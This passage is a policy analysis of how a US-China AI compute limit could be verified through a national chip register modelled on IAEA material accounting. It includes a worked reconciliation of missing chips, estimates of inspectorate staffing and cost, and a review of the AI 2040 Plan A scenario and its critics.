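The effect on honesty is harder to judge. In a combined system, a company that admits a mistake gives the rival evidence against its own government, so officials may press companies not to admit mistakes. With separate systems, a company can correct its figures without alerting the rival, but the state can also give the rival false figures. Falsifying them is riskier for the state when the same figures are used for electricity planning and export controls, because more people would notice a change. A combined system could reduce the pressure on companies by treating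 any error they report within a fixed period as a correction, without penalty.

Reports are more likely to outlast inspections if domestic law requires them. New START's data exchange continued for nearly three years after its inspections stopped, but ended when Russia suspended the treaty. A chip register required by domestic law would still exist after such a suspension, although the rival might no longer receive it. Without inspections, the register would also become less reliable as evidence. If a state with 5 million chips buys 600,000 a year, after one year up to 12 percent of its stock would be chips that no inspector had seen.

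A mixed design would keep most of the advantages. Companies would report to one national register with one set of definitions, and the treaty would specify which fields the rival receives. Reports on models and safety incidents would stay outside the treaty.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

Nuclear inspectors have combined reports and inspections for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Each plant keeps an account of its uranium and plutonium, and its government reports the figures to the agency. The plant also measures its stock from time to time, and inspectors check the result.

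For example, if a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520. If it measures 517, the missing 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors check whether measurement error could explain the gap. They also compare the gap with the amount that might be enough for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

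Finished fuel assemblies are easier to track than powder. Each has its own number, so inspectors count them and expect none to be missing. AI chips are more like fuel assemblies, so a discrepancy in a chip account means that a record is wrong or a chip is missing.

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. That averages fewer than three per facility, so the agency relies on records, seals and cameras between visits.

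### An account for chips

The same calculation works for a national stock of chips:

$$\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{removals} - \text{exports} = \text{expected stock}$$

The state in the running example starts the year with 10 million chips. It receives 600,000 new ones, destroys 5.5 million and exports 100,000:

$$10 + 0.6 - 5.5 - 0.1 = 5.0 \text{ million}$$

Someone else should hold a matching record for each change. Chipmakers have delivery records, both sides sign the destruction lists, and the importing country records the chips that arrive.

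Suppose inspectors count 4.92 million chips. The state is below its ceiling of 5 million, but 80,000 chips, or 1.6 percent of the expected stock, are unaccounted for. They may be broken or in transit, or they may be running somewhere inspectors don't know about. At half their peak rate, 80,000 H100s could complete a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

The gap would also let the state cheat if the ceiling applied only to chips that inspectors had counted. The state could hide 80,000 chips, legally buy 80,000 replacements and end up with 5.08 million chips. To prevent this, missing chips should count toward the ceiling until the state finds them or proves that they are gone. Owners would then have a reason to keep accurate records, because each missing chip would take up room under the ceiling for a new one.

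The account has a serious weakness because it can't reveal chips that the state never declared. Those chips are missing from both the opening stock and the inspectors' count, so the books still balance. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of AI verification, and "we have no other chips" is such a claim. Finding undeclared chips still depends on intelligence, factory records and challenge inspections.

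### Following the 80,000 chips

Most discrepancies should end without a diplomatic dispute, so the parties would start with the least intrusive check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a similar order, in which remote location checks come first and anomalies lead to video or on-site inspections. The table shows one possible procedure for a chip account, with suggested time limits.

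| Stage | Who acts | What they see | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The state's register office and the chips' owner | Their own records; the rival sees any amended figures | 7 days |
| Document review | Technical staff from both sides | Delivery, customs and repair records for the missing serial numbers | 30 days |
| Site visit | Inspectors, at either side's request | The buildings named in the request, under managed access | Starts within 48 hours |
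| Formal finding | A panel from both sides and neutral countries | The evidence, with customers' names removed | 30 days |

In a plausible hypothetical case, the state first finds that it recorded a delivery of 14,000 chips twice. The chipmaker confirms this, and the expected stock falls to 4.986 million. The gap is now 66,000 chips.

The document review explains most of the rest. On the day of the count, 46,000 chips were on trucks between two data centers, and inspectors find them at their destination. Another 12,000 had failed, and their owner returned them to a foreign manufacturer without reporting the export. After these corrections, the expected stock is 4.974 million and the count is 4.966 million, so 8,000 chips are still missing.

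The register lists all 8,000 chips in one warehouse. Inspectors visit and find 5,000 of them in crates in the building next door. The owner says the other 3,000 were shredded, but their serial numbers aren't on the signed destruction lists.

The panel then issues a finding that 3,000 chips remain unaccounted for. It records their type, where inspectors last saw them and why it rejected the owner's explanation. It doesn't have to decide whether the state cheated. The 3,000 chips still count toward the ceiling, and the other side can decide whether the loss justifies a response. The loss is 0.06 percent of the ceiling, so it would matter mainly to a rival that feared a secret training run.

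The order of the stages shouldn't give a cheater time to remove evidence. Once a gap appears, the sites involved should stop shipping chips and keep their camera recordings. Either side should also be able to go straight to a site visit if it has evidence that someone is moving or destroying the chips.

Honest errors would be common. If 300 sites each reported monthly and 1 percent of their reports contained a mistake, there would be 36 discrepancies a year. If corrections and documents resolved nine in ten of them, inspectors would need to make only about four visits. Both governments should keep a case confidential until the panel has finished, because an innocent explanation would be politically hard to accept after a public accusation.

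Governments may also be too reluctant to request a visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that formal challenge inspections tend not to happen when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in compute data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. For example, the trigger could be a gap of 1 percent of the expected stock, which is 50,000 chips here. But a state that knew the threshold could hide 40,000 chips every quarter, or 160,000 a year, without triggering an inspection. The system would therefore have to add up unexplained gaps over time.

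### Recruiting and paying inspectors

Six or seven pairs of inspectors could count 5 million chips in a working year if each pair could check 500 servers a day. At eight chips to a server, they would have 625,000 servers to check. Serial numbers and movement notifications would stop the state from moving chips between sites to have them counted twice. Counting every site in the same week would take about 500 inspectors, roughly five times as many as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs.

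How hard it is to recruit inspectors depends on what they have to judge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also say the OPCW loses expertise because it limits inspectors' service to seven years. Technicians and auditors can count chips and check delivery records, so the usual inspector salaries may be enough for verifying a simple cut. Verifying restrictions on how compute is used would require people who can tell whether a computing job is what the operator claims, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

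An inspectorate with 400 technicians and auditors at $105,000 each and 40 engineers at $1 million each would spend $82 million a year on salaries, about 0.05% of the $156 billion price of the chips given up. The harder problems may be getting governments to pay some inspectors ten times as much as others and stopping inspectors from taking jobs at companies they have just inspected.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether inspectors work for the two governments or for an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. The parties' own inspectors carried out verification 95 percent of the time in bilateral treaties, while an institution's inspectors did so 47 percent of the time in multilateral ones. For a multilateral AI treaty, they recommend a new organization that relies mainly on continuous monitoring, using data such as chip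 exports and electricity, and inspects sites when something looks wrong. An agreement between only the United States and China could start with their own inspectors and appoint neutral people to the panel.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes furthest in combining public transparency with treaty verification. In this scenario by the AI Futures Project, the US and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until 2040. Companies keep developing AI under shared limits, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan does not depend on a permanent cut in compute.

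*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the two countries would control chips. They would jointly supervise the supply of new chips and find existing ones by checking customer records and looking for large data centers, which are easy to spot. All of these chips would go to licensed data centers called "whitesites", where each country could send auditors to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Other auditors would work in the chip factories and make sure that new chips went to whitesites.

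Research transparency would let outsiders see new training methods and object to dangerous ones, while the chip audits would show who had the hardware to use those methods. Publication might also discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, because competitors could copy them. But in an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, a podcast host reported that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, had agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mainly on regulation.

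According to Alexander, the plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. That is higher than Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate, which left about 5 percent unaccounted for, although governments would have better records to work from.

The figure is also less reassuring for a single country than for the world. Alexander's conclusion that the US could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in whitesites doesn't follow from a global estimate. If the world has 20.2 million chips, the missing 1.5 percent is about 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If most of the missing chips were in China, they would be about 15 percent of its compute. After a 50 percent cut in the rest, China would have about 35 percent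 more compute than intended. If it had hidden only 1.5 percent of its own compute, the excess would be about 3 percent.

Alexander cites the authors' calculation that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That may be true in Plan A, where the legal projects keep growing. In the same online discussion, a critic proposed destroying many existing chips and the factories that make them. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips could then be a bigger strategic advantage, because nobody else would have much compute. A deep cut would therefore need a more accurate count of chips than Plan A does.

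### What critics say about Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan explains how each country would see what the other is doing, but not how they would settle disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. In the scenario, countries generally ban a practice when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

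If bargaining fails, the plan's remaining option is "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each country could destroy much of the other's compute but would lose its own. According to the critique, neither government is likely to accept such a risk without knowing what would happen before that point. A further objection in the critique is that experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

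The AI Futures Project replied that its authors had debated how many rules to include and preferred to let governments handle cases as they arose. They believe that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present one, and they invited critics to propose something better. That shouldn't be hard for a chip account, because two governments can agree in advance how many missing chips will trigger a visit, while they can hardly list every dangerous discovery.

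The same critique objects on privacy grounds that the plan's monitoring would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AI systems, and that only about 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps their data. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives. A chip register avoids the problem because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's messages.

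Political feasibility is a larger problem. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to research and time to catch up, but that Washington would probably reject the deal for the same reason. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification can't solve this, because the two sides would still disagree about who gains.

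Friedman also cites the authors' own estimates. Individually, they give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If the 48 percent assumes the agreement already exists, the chance that it happens and then lasts ten years without serious weakening is only about 2 to 8 percent. These estimates are for a worldwide agreement covering nearly all AI compute, so they don't apply well to a smaller cut between two countries, which would need fewer governments to agree and less new equipment.

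### Exchange information first, or negotiate limits too?

Commentators disagree about how the United States and China should begin cooperating on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a regular exchange between the two countries' technical experts on problems such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse. Neither side would make its actions depend on the other's. The two sides might discuss limits on AI later, once the exchange had restored some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that even discussions can go wrong, as they did in Geneva in May 2024, when the US sent technical experts and China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted toward politics and trade.

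Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, to a lesser extent, in the US. Friedman proposes a more gradual approach that would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. The useful measures he suggests include notifications and managed access to declared civilian clusters.

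If countries exchange information before any limits are in prospect, they have less reason to falsify their chip counts, and verifiers could compare those early figures with later declarations when checking a cut. But MacCarthy and Schonander's dialogue wouldn't collect chip counts, because it would cover model risks and exclude export controls, and counting China's chips would immediately raise the question of smuggling. Governments may also refuse to reveal where their chips are if they get nothing in return.

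Delay would also make verification harder. If compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, there would be almost 20 times as much to count after three years of talks. Governments that expected a cut would have time to hide chips before the baseline was set. Negotiating limits and reporting together would shorten that period and give each side a reason to disclose its stock, but a dispute over the limits could then delay the reports as well.

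The two approaches can overlap. IFP proposes that the US use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures before any agreement on limits. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also look for ways to develop verification methods that both countries trust, and explain how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a version of the agreement that governments would introduce in stages.

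The chip account is a good candidate for such early work. Experts from both countries could agree on what counts as a receipt or a removal, then test the definitions at one commercial data center in each country. Each side could deliberately put a few errors in its records to see whether the other found them. Neither government would have to reveal its national total or promise to give up any chips.
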